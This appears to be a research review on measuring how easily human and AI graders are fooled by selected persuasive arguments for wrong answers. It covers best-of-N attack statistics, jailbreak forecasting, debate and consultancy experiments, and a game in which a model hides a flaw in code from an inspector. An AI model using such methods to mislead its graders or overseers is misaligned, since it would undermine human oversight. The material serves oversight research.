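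In practice, repeated attempts to persuade a judge are rarely independent. In a test from *Jagged Judges* (2026), a persuader model reads the judge model's verdict and explanation, then writes a message meant to reverse the verdict. It can try up to ten times in the same conversation, and a third model checks after each reply whether the judge has changed its position. Feedback should make later attempts more persuasive than independent ones, but a judge that has already defended its verdict several times might become harder to persuade. The calculations below assume neither effect.

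### Why some questions hold out

Suppose that the grader accepts a randomly drawn argument for a wrong answer with probability p. All N arguments fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the any-of-N attack succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If p, the chance that one attempt fools the grader, were 9% for every question, 100 attempts would fool it on almost all of them. But p usually varies a lot between questions, because some wrong answers are easy to defend while others conflict with a plain fact that the grader can check. Extra attempts add nothing on questions where the attack has already succeeded, and little where p is tiny.

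Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out the consequences for attacks on chatbots. Despite the title, their attacks are any-of-N in the sense used here. They assumed that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1, with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and mean α/(α+β). These are not the α and β in earlier formulas. When α is below 1, many questions have a p close to zero.

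The share of questions on which all N attempts fail is the average of $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution. Multiplying the density by $(1-p)^N$ just replaces β with β+N, so the average is a ratio of two standard integrals:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta+N-1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}\,dp} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

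Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The last step holds for large N, when the second fraction is close to $N^{-\alpha}$.

Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. The mean of p is then 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, and the constant in front of $N^{-\alpha}$ is 1.69. The table compares a grader whose p follows this distribution with one whose p is 9% on every question.

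| Attempts per question | Questions still unfooled, p varies | Questions still unfooled, p always 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 59% | 39% |
| 100 | 26% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 11% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 4% | practically none |

The two graders have the same accuracy after one attempt but very different accuracy after 100. When p varies across questions, about 30% of the questions have a p below 1%, and 100 attempts fail to fool the grader on most of those. Each further tenfold increase in attempts fools the grader on about 60% of the remaining questions. Fooling it on 95% of all questions takes roughly 6,600 attempts per question.

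The Beta distribution assumes that the grader will eventually be fooled on every question, because it gives no weight to a p of exactly zero. A grader who can prove that some answers are wrong will never accept them, so the real accuracy curve would level off above the formula's prediction.

### Forecasting a large search from a small one

Few researchers can afford 1,000 human verdicts per question, so it would be useful to predict the result from 100. The obvious method is to estimate p for each question as the share of attempts that succeeded, then put it into $1-(1-p)^N$. This fails on the questions that matter most, those with no success in 100 attempts. In the example above, they make up 26% of the questions. The method sets their p to zero and predicts that all of them will survive 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 11%.

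Feng and colleagues instead estimate α from the number of successes on each question. If S(n) is the share of questions unfooled after n attempts, they predict

$$S(N) \approx S(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

In the example, this gives 26.4% × 0.1^0.4, or about 10.5%. They tested their estimator, SABER, on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two chatbots and two classifiers that decided whether an attack had worked. When predicting the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, SABER was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Its largest error was an underestimate of about six points. With 40 requests instead of 159, the average error grew from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

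They say that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their own formula implies the opposite. For a given share of questions on which the grader has not yet been fooled, extra attempts fool it on fewer of them when α is smaller.

The ranking of attackers can also change with the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attacker succeeded more often on the first attempt, but a method that made random changes to the request overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the success rates were about 75% for the trained attacker and 93% for random changes, according to one classifier. The Beta model can produce the same reversal. An attacker with α = 1 and β = 15 succeeds on only 6% of first attempts, compared with 9% in the earlier example. But after 100 attempts it has failed to fool the grader on only 13% of questions, compared with 26%, because there are fewer questions on which it almost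 never succeeds. In both cases, a researcher who chose an attacker by its first attempts would pick the wrong one for a large search.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed a problem closer to best-of-N. They aimed to test a small set of prompts and predict the highest probability of misbehaviour from any single prompt in a much larger set. For graders, the equivalent is to estimate how often people accept each of 1,000 arguments, then forecast the acceptance rate of the most persuasive argument in 100,000. This forecast matters for the worst case because it covers the most persuasive argument whether or not a judge model would find it.

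Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that its logarithm roughly follows a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}.$$

The fit for C and k uses the ten highest probabilities in the small set. To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose one argument in 100 has an acceptance rate above 10%, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 20%. The negative logarithm of the rate falls from 2.30 to 1.61, a factor of 0.70. Applying the same factor to each further tenfold step gives 1.13 (a rate of 32%) for one argument in 10,000 and 0.79 (46%) for one in 100,000.

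Jones and colleagues predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. In tests on requests for dangerous information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. A factor of ten is informative for a one-in-a-million event but useless for an acceptance rate that may be 10% or 100%. Two other tests involved larger probabilities. In one, they estimated each prompt's probability by sampling many responses, and the forecasts missed by 17 percentage points on average. In the other, which used multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, the average error was 5 points overall but 14 points where no probability in the small sample had exceeded 50%. Errors of that size would still allow a rough warning about a grader.

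Neither study tested its method on persuasive arguments. Both methods also assume that the larger search draws from the same source as the smaller one. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to what they learn, and they note that using only the ten highest values makes the forecasts sensitive to chance. Graders are easier to study than chatbots in one respect. Feng and colleagues had to use classifiers to judge whether an attack worked, and classifiers can be wrong. When a grader is judging an answer known to be wrong, an attack has worked if the grader accepts the answer.

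### Stronger attackers and weaker graders

A researcher can also spend the budget on a better attacker. Jones and colleagues compared prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller number from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that each Sonnet prompt cost 10 to 100 times as much. In one example, Sonnet's best prompts were more effective and improved faster as the number of prompts grew, but ten times as many Haiku prompts were still the better use of the budget. Using their forecasts, they picked the better option in 63% of 223 such comparisons. Always picking the option that won more often would have been right 54% of the time.

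For graders, the most useful experiment would fix the grader and vary the strength of a lone adviser. Kenton and colleagues instead kept Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser and varied the grader, from the much weaker Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, across nine tasks with 128 questions each. Stronger graders were generally more accurate. But weakening the grader isn't equivalent to strengthening the adviser, because a weak grader also makes mistakes that have nothing to do with persuasion, such as misreading the question.

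Kenton and colleagues varied the advocates' strength only in debate. They rated five debaters with chess's Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. On reading tasks, where the judge couldn't see the source text, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the debaters differed less in strength and the judge's accuracy varied less. In debate, a more persuasive model argues for the right answer as well as the wrong one, so we can't tell from these results how much the same model would lower the judge's accuracy as a lone, dishonest adviser.

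Kenton and colleagues also ran open consultancies, in which the consultant chose its own answer. Judges were less accurate when the consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when the researchers had assigned it one. The researchers suggest that the consultant's own mistakes were on harder questions. If so, a stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but on questions where the grader is also least able to notice them. The fooling rate could then rise with the model's strength even if its arguments were no more persuasive.

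Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the strength of attackers and overseers together. They used each model's Chatbot Arena Elo rating as the measure of its general ability, then gave it two more ratings per game, one as attacker and one as overseer. They modelled each game rating as flat at low general ability, then rising in a straight line, then flat again at high general ability.

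The slope of the middle part is the number of game points gained per point of general ability. Every 400 game points multiply the odds of winning by ten. Suppose an attacker fools a grader 20% of the time, and a new version has 400 more points of general ability. The rate stays at 20% if the slope is 0, rises to 31% if the slope is 0.25, and rises to 71% if the slope is 1.

In the main debate experiment by Engels and colleagues, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings barely changed. The researchers expected this because debaters with opposing goals work against each other. But in a game where one model hid a flaw in a program and another inspected it, the attacker's rating rose steeply with general ability and the inspector's barely changed. This game is more like consultancy, because nobody argues against the attacker. Stronger attackers won more often because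 they more often produced a program that met the game's technical requirements. Once a program met them, the inspector was no more likely to miss a stronger attacker's flaw. A fooling rate can therefore grow with attacker strength because stronger attackers make fewer blunders.

Engels and colleagues also extrapolated to an attacker 400 general points above the initial overseer, allowing intermediate models to supervise in steps where that helped. They estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% in the code game. Guessing gives 50% in debate, so the better result was barely above chance. The estimates come from models that were prompted rather than trained to deceive, and they rely on Chatbot Arena ratings, which partly measure what users like.

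Later work casts doubt on whether one number can describe an attacker's strength. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. One test asked the model to argue for a wrong answer in a group discussion, and another asked it to convince a listener of a factual error. Among the eight tests with reliable scores, the average correlation between model rankings was only 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Rankings tracked general capability on most of the tests of open, reasoned persuasion, but not on two of the three manipulation tests.

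Part of the reason is that capable models often refused the manipulative tasks, and Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero. Refusals lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter, so most of the disagreement had other causes. Choosing an attacker by its general capability score could therefore lead to a worse choice than testing how well each candidate defends wrong answers before the grader in question. A researcher who wants a strong attacker should run that test and record how often each candidate refuses.

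A grader's own ability doesn't reliably predict its resistance to persuasion either. Cai and colleagues' judge models made fewer errors when they knew the right answer, but this didn't make them immune. The judges averaged 93.2% accuracy on one set of questions, yet adding persuasive explanations to deliberately wrong answers raised the fooling rate from 16% to 23%. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered every question correctly by itself, but its rejection rate for the wrong answers fell by 6.2 percentage points when it saw the explanations.

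### A defence that looked better under a small search

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, show how a small budget can distort a comparison between graders. They studied models that score texts, including a retriever, which ranks passages by relevance to a search query. Their attack edited an irrelevant passage, kept the highest-scoring versions and repeated the process on those. It succeeded if the passage ranked first. They ran it against an ordinary retriever and one trained to resist such edits.

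| Search | Versions scored, at most | Ordinary retriever fooled | Defended retriever fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | about 8,000 | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| Larger | about 131,000 | 99.66% | 78.01% |

The attack beats the defence more than three-quarters of the time when it has 16 times the search budget, although the defence seems to nearly solve the problem against the smaller search. The defence still raised the average number of editing steps from 63 to 263 (counting failures as the maximum of 512). Tamber and colleagues report steps as well as success rates because, once a search succeeds nearly every time, the success rate can't distinguish a fragile grader from one that takes four times as many steps to fool.

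Attacks also didn't succeed steadily less often as the reward models grew. In a separate test, Tamber and colleagues attacked three reward models from one family with the same type of edits. The edits fooled the 1-billion-parameter model 86% of the time, the 3-billion model 57% and the 8-billion model 84%.

These attacks weren't arguments, and the editing often produced nonsense that no person would accept, so the percentages can't be applied to human graders. But the same problem with the comparison could easily arise in a study of persuasion. For example, a training course might cut graders' fooling rate under best-of-4 from 30% to 10% by teaching them to resist the arguments that best-of-4 usually finds, yet leave them just as vulnerable to arguments that take 1,000 draws or a trained attacker to produce.

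### When the curve stops rising

If the fooling rate levels off as N grows, the search might have reached the highest rate at which this grader can be fooled, or the attacker might have run out of new arguments. Suppose an attacker has only five distinct arguments for each wrong answer and otherwise rewords them. In the example at the start, with a perfect judge model, the fooling rate would stop at about 37% however many arguments the attacker wrote. An attacker with a wider range would reach 48% with 16 draws and 62% with 100. Any-of-N would also level off. If a language-model grader always gives the same verdict on the same argument, rewording an argument it rejects may never help.

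A saturated judge model produces a similar plateau. For example, it might rank most arguments perfectly but give the top tenth the same maximum score. Once N is large enough to include a few of these, the search picks among them at random. The average argument in the top tenth is about as persuasive as the best of 16 draws, so the fooling rate stays near 48% even with 1,000 draws, whereas it would reach 75% with a judge that could separate the top arguments. The judge's scores can help distinguish the two problems. Scores clustered near the maximum suggest saturation, while scores that stop rising well below it suggest that the attacker is repeating the same arguments.

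Selection can also fail from the start. When Kenton and colleagues had debaters use the best of four arguments instead of a single draw, judge accuracy hardly changed. They had prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the most persuasive of the four, and concluded that their version of best-of-N wasn't helpful. Both debaters used it, so any gains may also have cancelled out. This result is therefore poor evidence that judges resist selected arguments.

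Some apparent plateaus are slow growth. In the example with a perfect judge model, doubling the draws from 16 to 32 raises the fooling rate from 48% to 54%. With 100 questions and one verdict on each, either rate has a standard error of about five points, so a study could easily miss the increase. Any of these problems might have affected Khan and colleagues' consultants, whose persuasiveness stopped improving after 16 draws. Multiplying N by ten at each step makes continued growth easier to see.

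Even if the drop truly levels off as the search budget grows, the level it reaches depends on the attacker as well as the grader. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models as legal judges, defines a judge's persuadability for a particular pair of advocates as the distance between an advocate's win rate and 50%. If one advocate wins 65 of 100 cases and the other 35, the score is 0.15. If each wins 50, the score is zero, which could mean that the judge ignores the arguments or that the advocates are equally good. Replacing one advocate with a stronger model could change the score even if the judge stayed the same.

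A budget curve doesn't show how well a different attacker would do. The curve for the attacker with five arguments levels off at 37%, but a stronger model whose ordinary arguments fool the grader 40% of the time would exceed that with a single draw.

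## Errors in the measurement and how to design around them

A search can also make a grader look weaker than it is. Suppose a researcher has 20 arguments for one wrong answer, and each of them truly fools 30% of graders. She shows each argument to five graders and reports the rate for the most successful one. Let F(k) be the probability that an argument fools k or fewer of its five graders, which comes from the binomial distribution. All 20 arguments fool k or fewer with probability $F(k)^{20}$, so the expected number of graders fooled by the best one is

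$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\left[1-F(k)^{20}\right] = 1 + 1 + 0.97 + 0.46 + 0.05 \approx 3.5.$$

Dividing by five gives an observed rate of about 70%, although no argument fools more than 30% of graders. The winning argument happened to get gullible or inattentive graders. New graders would accept it 30% of the time on average.

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the error, because it has the same direction on every question. A study of 200 such questions would report 70% with a small standard error. Using more graders per argument reduces the error, but slowly. The best observed rate is about 50% with 20 graders per argument and 39% with 100.

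Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) notes that it also invalidates ordinary confidence intervals for the winner. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studies it on language model leaderboards. The paper defines the bias as the expected difference between the winner's observed and true scores, and shows that among equally good candidates it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The example above fits this pattern, with an excess of 40 points for five graders, 20 for 20 and 9 for 100. When Xu and colleagues used half of a benchmark's tasks to pick the top model and the other half to score it, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average. A statistical correction reduced the error to 0.73 points.

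The arguments in a real search differ in how often they fool graders, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Suppose true fooling rates follow a Beta distribution with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points. An argument that fooled four of its five graders then has an expected true rate of 40%, which is above average but half the observed 80%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared measured and held-out gains for the best of several rewritten prompts, and found that the measured gains were inflated by about as much as a model of the noise implied.

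Researchers who can't collect more data can apply a correction, such as the one in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which applies to both top-ranked treatments and top-ranked models. Using fresh graders is simpler, requires fewer assumptions and fits the question better. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the winning candidate's score from the performance to expect if someone reran the same search and used its winner on new data. For a grader, the second quantity is the fooling rate that a given search budget achieves.

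The same error appears when a researcher tries six attackers and reports the most successful, or picks the most gullible of 35 graders. If the grader is a language model that always gives the same verdict on the same argument, it will accept the winning argument again, so the result on that question is real. But if the researcher chose a persuasion strategy because it did best on 50 questions, she needs new questions to find out how well it works.

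### Wrong labels and arguments that change sides

The researcher may label a right answer as wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 supposedly wrong answers are actually right, and that a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The measured fooling rate is then 24% instead of 20%, and in a fifth of the apparent successes the grader was correct to accept the answer. A search that also chooses among answers makes this worse. If it keeps the 100 most convincing of the 1,000 answers, nearly half of those could be mislabelled.

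BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, shows how common bad labels can be. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) used language models to check every task, and they flagged 646 (57%) for ambiguous instructions, faulty tests or similar problems. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates with both ends included. The range from 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test required nine. Two debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them. Because the programs failed the test, the judge was counted as fooled. The automated check is also imperfect, although it independently found nine of ten problems that users had already reported.

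Experts should therefore check the labels without reading the arguments, which might persuade them too. If they check only the answers that fooled graders, they will miss mislabelled answers that graders rejected. The instructions also need to specify what the grader is judging. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found a solution with the right final number and an unproved central step. Rejecting it is a mistake if the grader is judging the final answer, but not if the grader is judging the proof.

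The opposite problem arises when an attacker starts out defending the wrong answer and ends up supporting the right one. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each questioned GPT-3.5 about four two-option problems in law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers chose the problems so that the model's own answer was wrong on one of the four. People reached the right answer on that problem in 72 of 192 cases (38%), but in 20 of those 72, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. Without those 20 cases, people were right 30% of the time, assuming the model never changed sides in the conversations that ended in a wrong answer. In another four of the 72, people seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

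A researcher can check which answer each written argument supports before any grader reads it. In a conversation, she has to check every reply and report the results with and without the cases where the replies drift away from the wrong answer they were supposed to defend.

### Repeated verdicts and suspicious graders

Most studies ask each grader for many verdicts, and these aren't independent, because a gullible person is gullible on many questions and a difficult question misleads many people. If G graders give n verdicts on Q questions, the standard error of a fooling rate p is roughly

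$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{s_q}{Q}+\frac{s_g}{G}+\frac{1-s_q-s_g}{n}\right)},$$

where $s_q$ and $s_g$ are the shares of the variation in verdicts that come from differences between questions and between graders. Take 120 graders who give ten verdicts each on 120 questions, with a fooling rate of 47%. Treating the 1,200 verdicts as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points. If questions account for 20% of the variation and graders for 5%, it is 2.6 points.

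Adding questions often lowers the standard error more than adding graders does. In this example, doubling both the graders and the verdicts lowers it to 2.3 points, while spreading the original 1,200 verdicts over 240 questions lowers it to 2.2. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, differences between questions were about three times as large as differences between people (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on a log-odds scale), probably in part because the model was wrong on some questions and right on others.

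Graders also learn what share of the answers they see are right. Suppose the evidence a grader has read triples the odds that an answer is right. If she believes half of all answers are right, she should give this one a 75% chance and accept it. If she has noticed that only one in five is right, she should give it a 43% chance and reject it. Her fooling rate falls, but she also rejects more right answers and is no better at telling right from wrong.

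Half of the answers shown to graders should therefore be right, as in consultancy, and graders shouldn't learn the results until the study is over. The researcher can also compare early verdicts with late ones and ask graders afterwards what share of the answers they thought was right. But people who know that a deployed model is usually right will trust it more than graders trust an even mix, so the fooling rate could be higher in use than in the test. The researcher could measure the difference by showing mostly right answers to a separate group of graders.

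### Time, tools and warnings

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether graders with more time and access to the internet would be harder to fool. They paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 two-option questions in the same fields, spending about 20 minutes on each. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then searched the web without AI tools. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

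Participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. A group who could earn $15 for each correct answer showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a participant who verified some of them may have come to trust the conclusion.

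The experiment gives less reason to think that research makes graders worse overall. Participants moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, and they ended with about 74% accuracy, close to what they would have got by always agreeing with the model. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing the model's answer reached 73%. Two of those ten beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, which could mean that reading the answer first held back the best researchers, but ten people are too few to tell. Half of the main group also received research questions written by GPT-4, but these didn't help, and experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to be useful. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the published version, Recchia and colleagues limit their null results to the simple methods and settings they tested.

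A study meant to measure the effect of time should assign time limits at random. It should also record each grader's belief before and after the argument, because a final verdict alone doesn't show whether the argument changed that belief.

Warning a grader about biased arguments can also make it less accurate. Elasky and colleagues told their language-model judges to treat a model's defence of its own answer as biased and to work through an example independently. When they removed these and two related instructions, one judge, Qwen3.5-35B, got better at grading programs that came with a one-sided defence. Its macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, rose from 0.69 to 0.77. With the instructions, it had sometimes rejected correct programs because of counterexamples it had invented using faulty arithmetic. A larger model from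 the same family barely changed. Another judge, gpt-oss-20B, did worse without the instructions, partly because it produced more verdicts in an unreadable format. A warning can make a grader reject everything more often, so the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers both matter here too.

### Why a critic helped in one study and hurt in another

Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 that debate could make judges much more likely to accept wrong answers, even though an opposing critic can point out the flaws in them. In one of their experiments, two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program, and the weaker GPT-5-nano judged which programs were correct, with the option to accept both, one or neither. The judge accepted 30% of wrong programs when it saw only the code, 39% when each model also defended its own program, and 90% when the two models debated. When both programs were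 wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 62% of the time without the debate format and 11% of the time with it. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge that sees two confident models answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published later the same year by the same two researchers and Goyal, reached a more favourable conclusion. Debate lowered the acceptance of wrong answers on three of five pairings of models. The paper found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarizing them. On one pairing where debate didn't help, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one.

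Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. In the experiment with the 90% rate, each model defended its own programs, so neither was assigned to argue that all the programs were wrong. In the later study, one model proposed an answer and an independent critic agreed or disagreed with it. This difference in roles can't fully explain the disagreement, because the earlier study also tested a single proposer with a critic, and debate seldom beat a one-sided defence there either. The judges were also weaker in the earlier study. One of them, Qwen3-4B, was a judge in both studies, and debate didn't help it in the later one.

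The later paper offers bad labels as another explanation. The earlier debates used a partly corrected version of BigCodeBench, but the later check found far more flawed tasks than the first correction had covered. These flaws may have mattered a great deal, because both GPT-5-mini programs passed the tests in 82% of rounds. When models solve nearly everything, a large share of the remaining failures may be valid programs that failed a faulty test. If a debater explained why such a program was valid and the judge agreed, the study counted a false acceptance. Bad labels can therefore account for some of the 90%, though it is unclear how much. The original post attributed the result to credulous judges instead. Rerunning the same two-sided debates with the same models on corrected labels would separate the two explanations.

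In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, half of the human participants read arguments for both answers before questioning the model. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other half did, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, though not more accurate overall. The accuracy result came from an unplanned analysis.

None of these proposers was trained to deceive or assigned a falsehood to defend, so the results don't show how well a critic protects against the most persuasive wrong argument. The two studies do show that a grader's fooling rate with a critic is a poor guide to its rate without one. A researcher should measure both rates on the same arguments.

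### Whether accuracy is the right metric

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that studies of oversight shouldn't use judge accuracy at all. Its example is a hypothetical procedure called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so judge accuracy under OpenTrust would be over 90% without any oversight.

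They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth. Let $p_\top$ be the judge's probability for the right answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_\bot$ the judge's probability for the wrong answer after a model has argued for that. The agent score difference is

$$\log p_\top - \log p_\bot.$$

If a judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability (natural log) is 0.29. Under OpenTrust the difference is zero, because the judge believes both models completely.

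This metric measures whether training against the judge would reward honesty, not how often the judge would be fooled. A second judge with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 has the same score difference of 0.29 but assigns wrong answers half the probability. A company deciding whether to use that judge as its last check would care about the 0.3, while one training a model against it would care about the difference.

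The objection is strongest against raw accuracy on answers that the model chose itself, and weaker against balanced accuracy. In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a quadratic score to avoid infinite values. By their formula, the difference then simplifies to $2(p_\top - p_\bot)$, which is a rescaling of balanced accuracy computed from the judge's probabilities, so the two measures would always rank judges in the same order.

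In a small demonstration with 100 questions and GPT-4o-mini as judge, consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37 out of 2 (roughly 58% balanced accuracy), compared with 1.24 for the judge alone (roughly 81%) and about 1.4 for debate (roughly 85%). These scores are averages over questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst score differences, since a judge that usually rewards honesty may still reward a rare and harmful lie.

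### A study that avoids these errors

The following design uses fresh graders and the numbers from the earlier examples, with three minutes per verdict.

| Stage | Procedure | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Two experts answer each question independently, without seeing any arguments, and the researcher keeps those on which they agree | 120 questions |
| Candidates | Several attackers write arguments for the right answer and for one wrong answer | 100 per answer, 24,000 in all |
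| Screening | Judge models from different families rank the arguments, and a checker removes any that change sides | Top 5 per answer, 1,200 in all |
| First panel | 300 people judge 40 questions each, giving ten verdicts on every argument | 12,000 verdicts, 600 hours |
| Measurement | 120 new people judge 40 questions each | 4,800 verdicts, 240 hours |

The researcher uses the first panel only to choose the most convincing argument for each answer, because the winner's curse inflates the chosen argument's measured success rate. If five arguments each fool 40% of people and ten graders see each one, the highest-scoring argument will fool about 58% of its graders on average.

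In the measurement stage, each new grader sees ten selected and ten unselected arguments for wrong answers, and the same numbers for right answers. No grader sees the same question twice. The unselected arguments are drawn at random from the original 100. Comparing them with the selected arguments for the same wrong answers shows how much the search raised the fooling rate. If the attackers and judge models behave as in the earlier example, that rate should be about 20% for the unselected arguments and 47% (with a standard error of about 2.6 points) for the selected ones.

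Arguments for right answers should be selected as heavily as arguments for wrong ones. Otherwise, polish would be a sign that an answer was wrong, and graders could learn to reject polished arguments. Selecting on both sides also shows whether the search exploits a general willingness to accept good writing. If selection raises the acceptance of both wrong and right answers by 15 points, the grader has mainly become more lenient, whereas a rise of 27 points for wrong answers and five for right ones means the grader has become worse at telling them apart.

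Testing another grading condition, such as a 15-minute limit or an opposing critic, takes another 120 graders and at least 240 hours, but not necessarily a new search. Reusing the arguments shows how much the condition helps against that set. But it may overestimate worst-case accuracy under that condition, because the people who chose those arguments had only three minutes and could have picked a claim that a quick web search would refute. To estimate the worst case for graders with 15 minutes, the first panel should also have 15 minutes.

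The researcher should fix the attackers, the search budget and the rules for excluding graders before the measurement stage. The report should then give:

- the acceptance rate in each of the four groups, with intervals that allow for repeated verdicts by the same graders and on the same questions;
- the number of candidates, judge models and human verdicts behind each selected argument, and how the attackers were trained or instructed;
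- who the graders were, what they earned, how long they had, which tools they could use, and what they knew about the share of wrong answers;
- how often attackers refused or changed sides, and how many labels the experts disputed;
- the fooling rate for each question, since an average of 47% could come from 120 questions that each fool about half of the graders or from 56 that fool everyone.

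## Whether the figure is a true worst case or a lower bound on vulnerability

Suppose a study avoids these errors and finds that its selected arguments for wrong answers fool 40% of fresh graders. The most persuasive possible argument for each question must do at least as well as the one the search found, so the graders' true vulnerability is 40% or more. In the earlier notation, if $\hat a$ and $\hat z$ are the wrong answer and the argument that the search chose for question $q$, then

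$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\min_{a,\,z}\bigl(1-G(q,a,z)\bigr)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q\left[1-G(q,\hat a,\hat z)\right].$$

Worst-case accuracy is at most the accuracy that the study measures, 60%. This holds however the researcher found the arguments, so even a crude search gives a valid upper bound.

Sampling error slightly raises the upper bound on worst-case accuracy. With a standard error of 2.6 points, the researcher can be 95% confident that the fooling rate is at least 40 − 1.645 × 2.6, or about 36%, and that worst-case accuracy is at most about 64%.

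The search gives no lower bound on worst-case accuracy. If it finds no argument that fools the grader, the inequality shows only that worst-case accuracy is at most 100%. Comparing two graders this way is also risky. If searches fool one grader 40% of the time and the other 10%, their worst-case accuracies are at most 60% and 90%, but the second could still be more vulnerable.

### What the search leaves out

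The grader's true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the measured accuracy because the researcher stopped at 100 candidate arguments, or because a stronger model would have written better ones. Extrapolating the budget curve helps with the first problem but not the second. Human writers may also miss better arguments, and the study's rules exclude others. If arguments can't exceed 300 words, the result provides little evidence about the grader's accuracy against a system that can write 3,000 words or answer objections over several days.

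Untried wrong answers can matter just as much. Suppose the search covers arguments for only one wrong answer per question, and each of those answers fools 40% of graders. If a different wrong answer would have fooled 70% on a quarter of the questions, the true worst-case average is at least 47.5%.

Researchers who attack image classifiers have the same difficulty. *Increasing confidence in adversarial robustness evaluations* (2022) notes that when an attack finds nothing, the classifier may be robust or the attack may be weak. It proposes running the attack on a modified task where a successful input is known to exist. If the attack misses that input, its failure on the original task is little evidence that the classifier is robust.

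A similar check should work for graders. A researcher could train a grader model to accept any argument with a particular feature, such as an appeal to a certain kind of expert, and see whether the search finds that weakness. If it doesn't, the search is too weak to trust. Finding it is some evidence that the search works, although real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

### No successes in 300 trials

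A run of failed attacks puts an upper limit on the attack's success rate. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all 300 fail is $(1-p)^{300}$. This equals 5% when p is 0.99%, so after 300 failures a researcher can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%. A single success among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would require about 3,000 trials without a success.

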